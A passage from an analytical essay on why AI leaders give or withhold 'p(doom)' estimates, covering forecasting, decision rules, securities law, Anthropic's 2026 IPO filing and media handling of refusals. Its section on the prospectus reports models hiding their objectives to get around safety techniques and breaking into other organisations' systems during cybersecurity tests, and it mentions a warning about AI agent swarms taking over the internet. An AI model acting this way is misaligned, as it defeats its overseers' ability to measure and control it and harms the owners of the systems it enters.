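This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, made a year earlier, that a good record on short-range questions is not a guide to whom to believe about extinction. The evidence also doesn't show that the superforecasters' low numbers are wrong. They misjudged how fast AI would improve, but even when the organisers told them to assume AGI by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose only to 1%.

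Shendruk dismisses the medians too, as "a bunch of baseless numbers" turned into a single one. But on the questions with known answers, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. It was no more accurate than extending the current trend, a method that can't be used for extinction because there is no trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly asks a panel of experts about AI. In May and June 2026, according to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Experts therefore still give numbers, though they differ from one another and their estimates depend on how fast AI progresses over the next few years.

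### Answering with an interval

Someone who thinks no single figure is defensible can give an interval instead, which statisticians call an imprecise probability. A person who says "2% to 40%" means that the evidence gives them reason to set aside the values outside that range, but not to choose between the values inside it. They aren't claiming that the truth must lie in the range.

Whether an interval is precise enough depends on the decision. Imagine a safety measure that would remove a tenth of the risk, at a cost equal to 0.1% of everything a catastrophe would destroy. If L is the value of what would be lost, the measure is worthwhile when

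0.1 × p × L > 0.001 × L, which means p > 1%

For someone whose interval is 2% to 40%, the measure is worth between two and 40 times its cost, so they should support it and don't need to narrow their estimate. If their interval is 0.1% to 40%, the measure could be worth anywhere from a tenth of its cost to 40 times its cost, and they can't decide whether to support it from the interval alone.

The tournament's medians for extinction by 2100 fall on either side of the threshold, so the measure is worth its cost at the experts' 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. If it cost 0.03% instead of 0.1%, the threshold would fall to 0.3% and both groups should favour it. Disagreement about p(doom) matters only for measures whose threshold lies in the disputed range. Participants seem to have reached a similar conclusion. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 extra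 researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

In real life, nobody knows what fraction of the risk a measure would remove, which may be a bigger problem than not knowing p. The measure in the example also sacrifices far more than most proposals for making AI safer would. Counting only people alive today, 0.1% of the loss is eight million lives.

When a probability interval doesn't settle a decision, people need another rule. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed judging each option by its worst expected result. For the interval of 0.1% to 40%, the worst expected loss is 40% of L without the measure and 36.1% with it, so their rule favours the measure. The economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that people keep the status quo unless a change looks better across the whole interval, which here would mean not adopting the measure. Narayanan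 and Kapoor's burden of proof works much like Bewley's rule. Much of the argument about whether governments should act on uncertain risks is about which of these rules to follow, so a better estimate wouldn't necessarily end it.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests measuring the evidence itself. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. If you had to name a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. But that answer hides how much you don't know, which the gap between 1/6 and 4/6 shows.

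By Lohn's method, someone who gives a p(doom) of 25% might have strong evidence, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and the rest pointing the other way. Or they might have almost no evidence, with belief at 0.1% and plausibility at 99.7%. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for the probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against. Hassabis could answer the two questions about evidence without implying any precision.

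Lohn admits that belief and plausibility don't always work as lower and upper limits on a probability, that the rules for combining several experts' answers can give paradoxical results, and that experts would still be quantifying something nobody can know. A person who can't defend 5% will also struggle to explain why their range stops at 40% and not 45%. But the exact end of the range rarely matters as long as both numbers are on the same side of the threshold. Someone who can't rule out anything between 0% and 100% could say so, though they would have no grounds for calling the risk "very low".

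### Hassabis's forecasts for AGI

Hassabis does give numbers for some very uncertain events. In July 2025, he refused to give Lex Fridman a p(doom) because it would suggest false precision, but in the same conversation he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%. He has since given further forecasts in years.

AGI has no reference class either, and its arrival depends on discoveries that nobody has made. Forecasts of it vary widely. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, while experts gave 9%. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people don't agree on what AGI is. They accept a forecast of a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 only because Metaculus, the forecasting site that published it, defined parity by performance in exams.

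There are still decent reasons to treat the two questions differently. Forecasters can extend trends in computing power and test scores, and Hassabis sees Google DeepMind's unreleased systems. Anyone can check in 2030 whether he was right. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar exception for AI milestones, and Narayanan co-wrote a study of such forecasts. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expects AI to use 7% of American electricity by 2030 and to assist in 18% of working hours. To forecast doom from AGI, a forecaster must also judge whether people could control such a system, and Hassabis has much less evidence about that.

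These differences could justify a wider range for doom than for AGI, but they don't support the reason Hassabis gave. "About 50%" doesn't imply great precision, and Fridman's listeners could tell it was an educated guess. A p(doom) of "somewhere between 1% and 30%" would have been just as clearly approximate.

### Amodei and Hinton answer anyway

Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Dario Amodei for his p(doom) at the company's conference in Washington in September 2025. "I really hate that term," Amodei replied, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. He then said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well".

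He evidently didn't mean this as a careful forecast. The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future in which AI turns out moderately well or causes serious harm that people recover from. "Really, really badly" could also include many outcomes besides extinction. Still, the answer tells listeners that Amodei thinks a very bad outcome is much less likely than a very good one, but far too likely to ignore. They can disagree with him on either point, which they couldn't do if he had only said the risk was "non-zero".

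Geoffrey Hinton is harsher about such numbers than Altman has been. He calls them wild guesses, and Axios reports that he told CNN that people who offer them are "just giving you their gut feeling". But he has worked on neural networks for decades, so his gut feeling is of some interest even if nobody can verify it. He lowered his estimate from above 50% to between 10% and 20% because other people were less worried, and that change is more revealing than the number itself. Someone who claimed to have measured the risk would have had no reason to make it. Hinton is treating his estimate as one uncertain opinion among several, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

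Hinton and Hassabis therefore agree that nobody knows much. They disagree about whether a guess is worth sharing, and Hassabis has some reason to worry about how people will interpret one. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, who as head of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. In their view, experts turn vague fears into numbers and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears, so everyone might as well use words throughout. They praise the 2023 statement on extinction risk for its bluntness, though they strongly disagree with it.

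But Khan's remark was puzzling only because she gave a number. If she had said that the risk was "non-zero" and that she was an optimist, nobody would have known that her optimism allowed for a roughly one in seven chance of disaster. Hassabis could give a range and label it a guess, as Hinton does, so his uncertainty alone doesn't explain why he gives none.

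## Legal, commercial and messaging motives

People might also withhold a p(doom) because of lawyers, investors or public relations, but they seldom say so. Some claims about these motives are documented, because the speaker or the company has stated the motive. Observers infer others from timing, money or tone, and some claims have no evidence. The claim that lawyers are responsible is unsupported, since no source discussed here shows that legal advice caused any particular refusal. Such advice is confidential, so it would rarely become public even if it were common. Still, American law gives AI companies several reasons to be careful with numbers.

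### How a number could cause legal trouble

The Securities Act of 1933 forbids a company to offer shares to the public before it has filed a registration statement describing the business to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, has long held that publicity can count as an offer if it stirs up interest in the shares. Companies therefore watch what they say during the "quiet period" around a share offering. If a company breaks the rule, people who bought shares have a year to demand their money back. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders while the company's offering was pending. Google reprinted the interview in its prospectus and warned investors that it might have to buy back shares.

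Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. The announcement gave no price or number of shares, and cited an SEC rule that lets a company mention a planned offering if it says very little. Another SEC rule protects a company's statements made more than 30 days before it files publicly, if they don't refer to the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them circulating during those 30 days. Evan Hubinger posted his estimate of more than 10% about 48 days before Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, but the filing date was still uncertain when he posted. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) expected the prospectus within three weeks, which would have put his post inside the 30 days. An employee's personal post may not count as the company's statement anyway.

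The quiet period doesn't explain the best-known refusals. Google has been a listed company since 2004, so Demis Hassabis wasn't waiting for an initial offering when he called the risk "non-zero". The quiet period also didn't stop Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, from talking about AI risk. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he warned in September that AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's draft had been with the SEC for three months by then.

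Companies must also avoid misleading investors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy shares can sue over a false or misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A p(doom) is an opinion, and in *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company has done less to support it than a reasonable investor would assume. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A prospectus that put the risk of extinction at 1% based only on the chief executive's hunch might mislead investors in the same way.

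Silence is often legally safer than an answer. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had falsely denied holding merger talks, the Supreme Court noted that silence isn't misleading under the main anti-fraud rule unless there is a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" generally counts as silence. Altman's and Hassabis's replies, "very low" and "non-zero", go further than "no comment" because they make claims about the risk, but they would be much less useful to a plaintiff than a percentage.

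The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" that gives companies some protection from private lawsuits over predictions and other forward-looking statements, if they come with meaningful warnings. It covers only companies that already report to the SEC, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. If a p(doom) counts as a forward-looking statement at all, Google's parent company could try to claim this protection, but Anthropic couldn't have done so during its offering.

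Securities law gives an executive more reason to avoid a low p(doom) estimate than a high one. An investor who lost money after an AI disaster might sue over an estimate of 0.1%, but would struggle to argue that an estimate of 25% had misled them into buying shares.

In injury suits, a high p(doom) estimate is riskier for a company than a low one. Negligence depends partly on which harms the company could foresee, and punitive damages often depend on whether it consciously disregarded a danger. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can generally use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerns the employee's job and the employee made it while working there. A post about alignment by Anthropic's head of alignment science seems to meet both conditions.

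Juries may also dislike companies that put numbers on deaths. In an experiment with nearly 500 people eligible for jury service, published in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that participants tended to punish a company more if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer that nobody write such numbers down.

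A p(doom) estimate would matter in court only after a disaster smaller than extinction, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital. The victims' lawyer could tell the jury that the company's own experts feared much worse and carried on. The defence would reply that a fear about future superintelligence isn't knowledge of a defect in today's product. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that courts should make developers pay punitive damages for the uninsurable risks they take, even if they haven't been malicious. Under his proposal, a company's own estimate of those risks could directly affect what it owed.

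But refusing to give a number offers a company only limited legal protection. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so none of them could plausibly tell a jury that he was unaware of the danger. Calling the risk "non-zero" also shows awareness of it. A percentage would make the evidence more vivid, and perhaps much more persuasive, but it would add little to the proof of what the company knew.

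### The posts by Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. After three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

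Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. According to Coxon, researchers see the dangers clearly but continue because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide on their own whether to develop such systems.

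*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Coxon's claim that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade ends. Coxon insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

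Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, then wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* notes that Marks was speaking in a personal capacity and that he gave commercial pressure as one reason companies carry on. It also reports that Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low, but worried about superintelligence emerging once AI systems help to build their successors.

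Anthropic had no immediate comment for the Associated Press, according to the AP story that MPR News published as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). A spokesperson later told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". The spokesperson also supported a lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to pace the release of powerful models. In the remarks City AM quotes, Anthropic neither adopts nor disowns the 10% given by its employee Hubinger, in effect declining to give a number itself.

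Many people thought the post was either a communications disaster or, as Axios put it, "a calculated dose of fear marketing" just before a share offering. In a letter to Andy Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD, the British politician Darren Jones mentioned both the fears for humanity and the accusations of "marketing hype", and concluded that governments should step in either way.

The marketing theory rests mainly on the timing of the posts, since no instruction, approved draft or payment is known to be behind any of them. The posts also make poor advertisements. Coxon accused his employer of irresponsibility and resigned, and Hubinger told potential customers and shareholders that the company lacked a plan for its most important problem. A company that wanted to exploit fear would presumably prefer its experts to say that AI was terrifying and that the company knew what to do.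 If the posts had been a campaign to increase interest in the shares, they would have been the sort of publicity that the Securities Act restricts.

Goedecke observes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that researchers have held and written about this belief since the mid-2000s. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so the belief can't have started as a way to sell its shares. People can still choose a convenient moment to voice a long-held belief, but Coxon's resignation explains the timing of Hubinger's reply well enough.

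Calling the post a gaffe assumes that Hubinger broke a rule or upset a plan, and there is no evidence of that either. People in his field have discussed these numbers for years, and he may simply have done the same by agreeing with a colleague in public, without expecting to reach 100 million people.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares in the United States must describe the main factors that make the investment risky, but they don't have to give probabilities. In *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), Semafor wondered how the Wilson Sonsini lawyers working on Anthropic's offering would handle the risk of civilisation ending, and suggested some joke risk factors.

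Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in October that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. Anthropic said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so it might become less able to measure how well aligned they were. It also said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic incident.

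Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's risk factors ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. She also reports that the company disclosed four models that had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) shows that the key phrase was already in a draft Reuters saw in September. Risk factors took up roughly 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of that draft, or 31%. In the October filing, Ortutay counted 93 of 335 pages, or 28%. The two counts may not cover the same parts of the document, but based on them, Anthropic does not appear to have buried the warnings or greatly expanded them in the weeks after the panic. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, devoted about 38 of 277 pages in its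 own prospectus to risk factors.

The language is milder than what Anthropic's staff had said. "Could pose", like "non-zero", fits almost any probability, and the passages quoted in these reports include neither Hubinger's 10% nor the 25% that Amodei gave in 2025. In his newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, plays the danger down "quite a lot", and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Under the SEC's plain-English rule, companies are supposed to write their risk factors in the active voice.

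Risk factors in a prospectus protect a company from investors who might later complain that nobody warned them, so lawyers have good reason to include every danger they can think of. An alarming sentence there is therefore weaker evidence of sincere fear than the same sentence in a private email. The lack of a percentage is also weak evidence of concealment, because prospectuses rarely give percentages for risks of this kind. Anthropic's mention of extinction is more notable, because Reuters found that few if any other listed companies had mentioned it.

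### What companies tell their staff

No leading AI company is known to have published guidance for employees on how to answer the p(doom) question. The nearest documented example of an effort to keep public statements to agreed wording is the public request by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that industry leaders tone down their rhetoric. Because Lehane was addressing the industry, his request doesn't show what OpenAI tells its own staff, or whether Altman was following anyone's advice when he called the odds "very low".

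Some AI companies have restricted what employees can say after they leave. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from those terms. Two months later, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and promised not to enforce them against anyone with safety concerns. The clauses covered criticism of the employer in general, so they could have discouraged someone from saying that OpenAI's work had a 20% chance of killing everyone, though no company is known to have used one for that purpose.

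Since January 2026, California has protected certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible people within the company. This protection does not extend to posts on X. Hubinger and Marks posted under their own names while employed at Anthropic, which suggests that the company either allowed such statements or failed to prevent them. Marks's remark that he spoke in a personal capacity is consistent with either explanation.

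Coxon's account of executives who soften their language is the best evidence that public answers understate private fears. He worked at two of the leading companies and says he heard the executives himself. But he doesn't name them or say whether any of them had declined to give a p(doom), so applying his account to a particular refusal would be unfair.

*Mikhail Samin's Shortform* makes nearly the opposite accusation about Anthropic. Samin says that Jack Clark, one of its founders, talks about alignment in public, but that Anthropic is hardly more honest than OpenAI about existential risk when it talks to government officials. He invites readers to ask the officials but provides no record of what anyone told them, so the claim is unsupported unless someone produces one.

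### Whether alarm pays

People who suspect a commercial motive disagree about whether alarming numbers help or hurt a company commercially. Some think they advertise how powerful its technology is, in which case refusing to give a number would be bad for business. Others think they frighten customers, voters and regulators, so a sensible executive would avoid them. Self-interest would then explain the refusals more easily, but Amodei's 25% estimate would be harder to explain.

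Some evidence suggests that alarm doesn't put investors off. After the September posts, Axios asked the S&P analyst Naveen Sarma whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and he said "No" (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). Mandeep Singh, head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought the attention was welcome before a share offering. Some thought the danger might even increase sales, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI.

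Investors' indifference is understandable. A 10% chance that everyone dies within ten years, spread evenly over the period, would be about 1% a year, which is small compared with the ordinary risks of owning shares in a young technology company. Selling the shares wouldn't help either, since government bonds would be as worthless as Anthropic shares if everyone died. A risk of losing customers to a competitor can therefore matter more to the share price than a risk of extinction. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, told Axios that he worried far more about an operational failure like the faulty update that hurt CrowdStrike.

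Warnings about AI may also attract staff. Samin argues that Anthropic's public language appeals to people who worry about AI, and that dozens of them work on making its models more capable although they wouldn't do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. That seems plausible, since people like to work for companies that share their concerns. But it is an inference, and the same language would attract the same people if Anthropic's founders were sincere.

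*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) suggests that talk of extinction also benefits AI executives, whatever they believe, by drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes. In September, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development while opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. Their talk may have this effect, but a convenient effect isn't evidence of a motive. The talk was also not convenient for everyone, since AI stocks had fallen in the days before the article appeared.

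The drawbacks of raising alarm are easier to document. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Axios that some of his peers feared the White House might respond by taking a stake in Anthropic, which would dilute theirs. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that Hubinger's warning might complicate Anthropic's offering. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Jones called for a multinational treaty. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*, CNBC had heard that Anthropic would list public hostility to AI as a key risk in its prospectus.

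Acknowledging the danger also gives critics something to quote. On 18 November, before the share offering, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined a statement attacking Anthropic for warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Amodei had signed the center's warning about extinction in 2023.

Many technology executives have played down fears about AI. If fear sold the technology, one would expect most of them to spread it. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg described fear of an AI takeover as more hysterical than valid. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *WIRED* he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the *New Yorker* that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Some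 of them may think differently by now, but their companies made enormous amounts of money from AI without promoting fear of it.

Zuckerberg reportedly had a motive for playing the risk down. Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* (2021) that Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to stop spreading alarm, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. This is a journalist's account of a private dinner, and it doesn't concern Hassabis or Altman, but it is more specific than any evidence offered for the marketing theory.

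A large company with many other products may have more to lose from regulation than a start-up that needs to persuade investors its technology will change the world. So warning about AI risk could still be profitable for Anthropic, even though other executives dismiss the risk. But their dismissals make it hard to believe that everyone in the industry sees such warnings as an obvious way to make money.

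### How to tell the motives apart

Since commercial motives could explain almost any answer, it is better to ask what evidence would count for one motive and against another.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Hassabis give no number because nobody can work one out | Documented, in their own words | Whether they give numbers in private |
| OpenAI's policy chief wants calmer rhetoric | Documented | Whether OpenAI's staff receive similar instructions |
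| Executives fear more than they admit in public | Inferred from Coxon's account | Emails or minutes from the same months as their interviews |
| Hubinger's post was marketing | Inferred from its timing | An instruction or an approved draft |
| Anthropic is less frank with officials than with the public | Unsupported | Notes of the meetings |
| Lawyers told a particular leader to withhold a number | Unsupported | The advice, or the leader's own account of it |

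Private statements are especially useful because people have less reason to perform in an email they expect to stay private. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of these public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Three months earlier he had written on his blog that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His private and public worries seem to have matched at the time, before he had a company to promote, though the email doesn't show what he thinks now.

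A change of wording when a company prepares to sell shares would be another clue. The best test would be to ask the same person the same question before, during and after the offering. If Amodei refused to repeat his 25% estimate during the offering and gave it again once the restrictions ended, legal caution would be the obvious explanation. A difference between his interview and his company's prospectus is much weaker evidence, because a prospectus is a legal document written by dozens of people.

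Hassabis has given much the same answer since February 2024, with no initial public offering in prospect. Eliezer Yudkowsky also objects to the question, and he has no AI company to protect, so commercial motives aren't necessary for a refusal. They could still contribute to Hassabis's, since Google has customers and regulators to consider. If he gave a number in an anonymous survey, where it couldn't be linked to Google, that would suggest that he minds the publicity more than the imprecision.

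## How interviewers, headlines and lists handle a refusal

When someone refuses to give a p(doom) number, interviewers press for more, editors pick a few words for the headline, and somebody may add the reply to a list of p(doom) values. Any of these steps can make a guarded answer look more alarming, more reassuring or more evasive than it was.

### Asking again

Interviewers have several ways to press a guest for a number. Some of the examples below come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book. Others come from Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates, which has a regular segment called "What's Your P(Doom)?"

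| Technique | Guest | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the question | Sam Altman, 2026 | A remark that nobody could know the exact number |
| Asking for a range | Sam Altman, 2026 | Nothing more definite than "very low" |
| Suggesting a figure | Sam Altman, 2026 | "Unacceptable", but no estimate |
| Giving the interviewer's own figure | Sundar Pichai, 2025 | "Pretty high", before anyone responds to the danger |
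| Giving the interviewer's own range | Jan Leike, 2023 | Agreement with 10% to 90% |
| Making the question personal | Victoria Krakovna, 2023 | About 20% |
| Splitting the question in two | Justin Helps | 95% for one part |
| Inviting a rough guess, then asking again later | Destiny, 2026 | 5% |

Only the last four techniques produced numbers, but that doesn't show they work better. Leike, Krakovna, Helps and Destiny all seem to have been willing to guess, and nobody is known to have tried these techniques on Altman.

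Alyson Shontell of Fortune suggested 10% to Altman in September. *Altman says OpenAI's IPO 'won't happen this year'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives a fuller version of his reply. "Whether it's 10 or eight or six", Altman said, everyone in the field has a tremendous responsibility, and he believed they could avoid taking "any of those numbers of risk". He didn't endorse any of these numbers, but a careless editor could easily list him at 6% to 10%.

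The obvious next question was whether the real risk is above or below 10%, but Reuters reports no answer to it. A guest needs very little precision to answer a threshold question like this, because it only requires comparing the risk with a number someone else has chosen. Altman's answers about 10% and then 1% would show whether his estimate was above 10%, between the two or below 1%.

Suggesting a number can also influence the answer. In an experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel in front of participants, then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Leike's interviewer said his own p(doom) was probably between 10% and 90%. Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, said he would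 probably give the same range, but he might have given a narrower one if he had answered first.

An interviewer instead asked Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, for the probability that she personally would die from AI before 2100. Making the question personal did get a quick answer, 20%. That figure is not quite a p(doom), because it includes accidents that kill her but leave most people alive, and excludes any extinction that happens after she has died of something else.

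Shapira asked Destiny, a live streamer who had been agnostic about whether AI would end humanity, for a "wild guess" that might be off by a factor of ten. Shapira asked near the start of the episode and again after almost an hour of argument, by which time Destiny's figure had risen to 5%. With that margin, 5% could mean anything from 0.5% to 50%, so nobody could accuse Destiny of false precision.

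With Helps, who makes science videos for the YouTube channel Primer, Shapira separated whether AI can kill everyone from whether it will if it can. Helps put the chance that an AI able to kill everyone would do so at about 95%, but thought that today's AI was still a long way from being that capable. His overall p(doom) for the next few decades could therefore be far below 95%.

The episode with the computer scientist Moshe Vardi shows what an interviewer can learn from an answer in words rather than a number. Shapira gave the chapter that follows the p(doom) question the title "We're Not Doomed, 'We're Screwed'", and later chapters cover AI's effects on jobs and people's sense of purpose. Someone who expects harms like these could have a low p(doom) and still be very worried.

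None of these interviewers asked what the guest would bet. A bet on extinction can work if the person who expects doom gets the money first, since nobody could collect winnings afterward. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. That amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which might appeal to someone who expects doom or to someone who needs cash and can't borrow it more cheaply. So accepting such a bet would reveal little about a leader's p(doom).

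### What the headlines suggest

TMZ ran a headline about Altman refusing to give a p(doom) number. A line below it added that robots probably wouldn't wipe us out, "But No Promises!!!" Altman had also said the odds were "very low", but people who read only the headline would have missed that and might have suspected he was hiding something.

Fortune's headline on Royle's interview with Lila Ibrahim says the Google DeepMind executive "warns" that the odds are "not zero". That verb makes a very weak claim sound alarming. Fortune then promises to reveal "just how likely" Ibrahim thinks doomsday is, but she gave only a lower bound. The article cites Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% and Dario Amodei's 25% two paragraphs after her reply, and a reader might well assume that Ibrahim has a similar figure in mind. Shontell likewise quoted figures for Elon Musk and Amodei when introducing her interview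 with Altman, who gave none.

Reuters' headline on the Altman interview was misleading in another way. As published in the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle, it has Altman calling AI extinction risk "unacceptable" and doesn't mention the 10%. This sounds as though he had assessed the danger from AI and found it too high, when he was rejecting a level of risk that Shontell had suggested. The line below the headline does explain that he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate. The Jerusalem Post ran the same report under a headline about OpenAI's share offering and rogue AI, without the word "extinction".

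The following month Altman used Hassabis's phrase, telling Vanity Fair that the chance of AI ending human civilisation was "non-zero" and that this was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI. He acknowledged that some people use the danger as an excuse to concentrate power, but said this didn't mean the danger wasn't real. Zhao brought the interview to Chinese readers in *Altman深度访谈*, an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Its headline leads with a non-zero risk of human extinction, a narrower claim than Altman's, since people could survive the end of civilisation. Readers who saw "very low" in July might take "non-zero" in October for a change of mind, though the two are compatible.

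In experiments published in 2014, the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found that misleading headlines affected what people remembered and inferred even after they had read the full article.

People who do give numbers also get misquoted. Shendruk, in an essay complaining that people trust such figures too much, gave Evan Hubinger's deadline as 2030 instead of 2036. A leader who expects to be misquoted has some reason not to give a number. They could also state the outcome and the deadline in the same sentence as the number, which would make them harder to leave out.

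### How the lists record people who refuse

In December 2026, the widely read online table that lists Altman and Hassabis at ">0%" covered 39 people. The comparison below puts the table's entries for four people next to their own words. Each of the four has refused the question, objected to it or answered it in parts.

| Person | Entry | What the person said |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | >0% | "Big enough to take seriously" (2025, second-hand), "very low" (July 2026), "non-zero" (October 2026) |
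| Hassabis | >0% | "Non-zero" (2024), "probably non-negligible" (2025) |
| Yudkowsky | >95% | Near-certain doom if anyone builds superhuman AI, but no overall figure |
| Christiano | 50% | 46% for an irreversibly ruined future, 22% for AI takeover, 20% for most people dying (2023) |

The entry for Hassabis is accurate for 2024, though it omits his later, slightly stronger answer. Altman's entry is worse because it reduces his 2025 phrase, which a footnote gives, to ">0%", the weakest possible claim. The table also leaves out "very low", the only one of his replies that puts an upper limit on the risk.

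Yudkowsky's entry seems to treat a conditional probability as an overall one. Suppose he thinks doom is 99% likely if somebody builds superintelligence and 5% likely if governments stop it. His overall p(doom) would then exceed 95% only if he put the chance of governments stopping it below about 4%. He may well be that pessimistic. Others attribute even more certainty to him. AI Impacts' own list puts him at "~1" for AGI killing literally everyone, based on a 2022 essay. Hinton has put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%, which *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* denies, calling that much confidence "insane". A p(doom) of 95% leaves humanity a one in 20 chance of avoiding doom, compared with one in 100,000 at 99.999%.

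The table's figure for Paul Christiano is close to his estimate of the chance of a ruined future, but more than double his estimate of the chance that most people die. A footnote explains this, but readers who only look down the column will miss it. The table also omits his September 2026 estimate of a 15% chance of losing control of AI within three years.

The dates can also be misleading. The table lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, at 5% to 50%, dated May 2025. Legg gave that answer in 2011, and May 2025 is when somebody looked up the page. He was also answering a narrower question, about extinction caused by badly designed AI within a year of roughly human-level AI, and he added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

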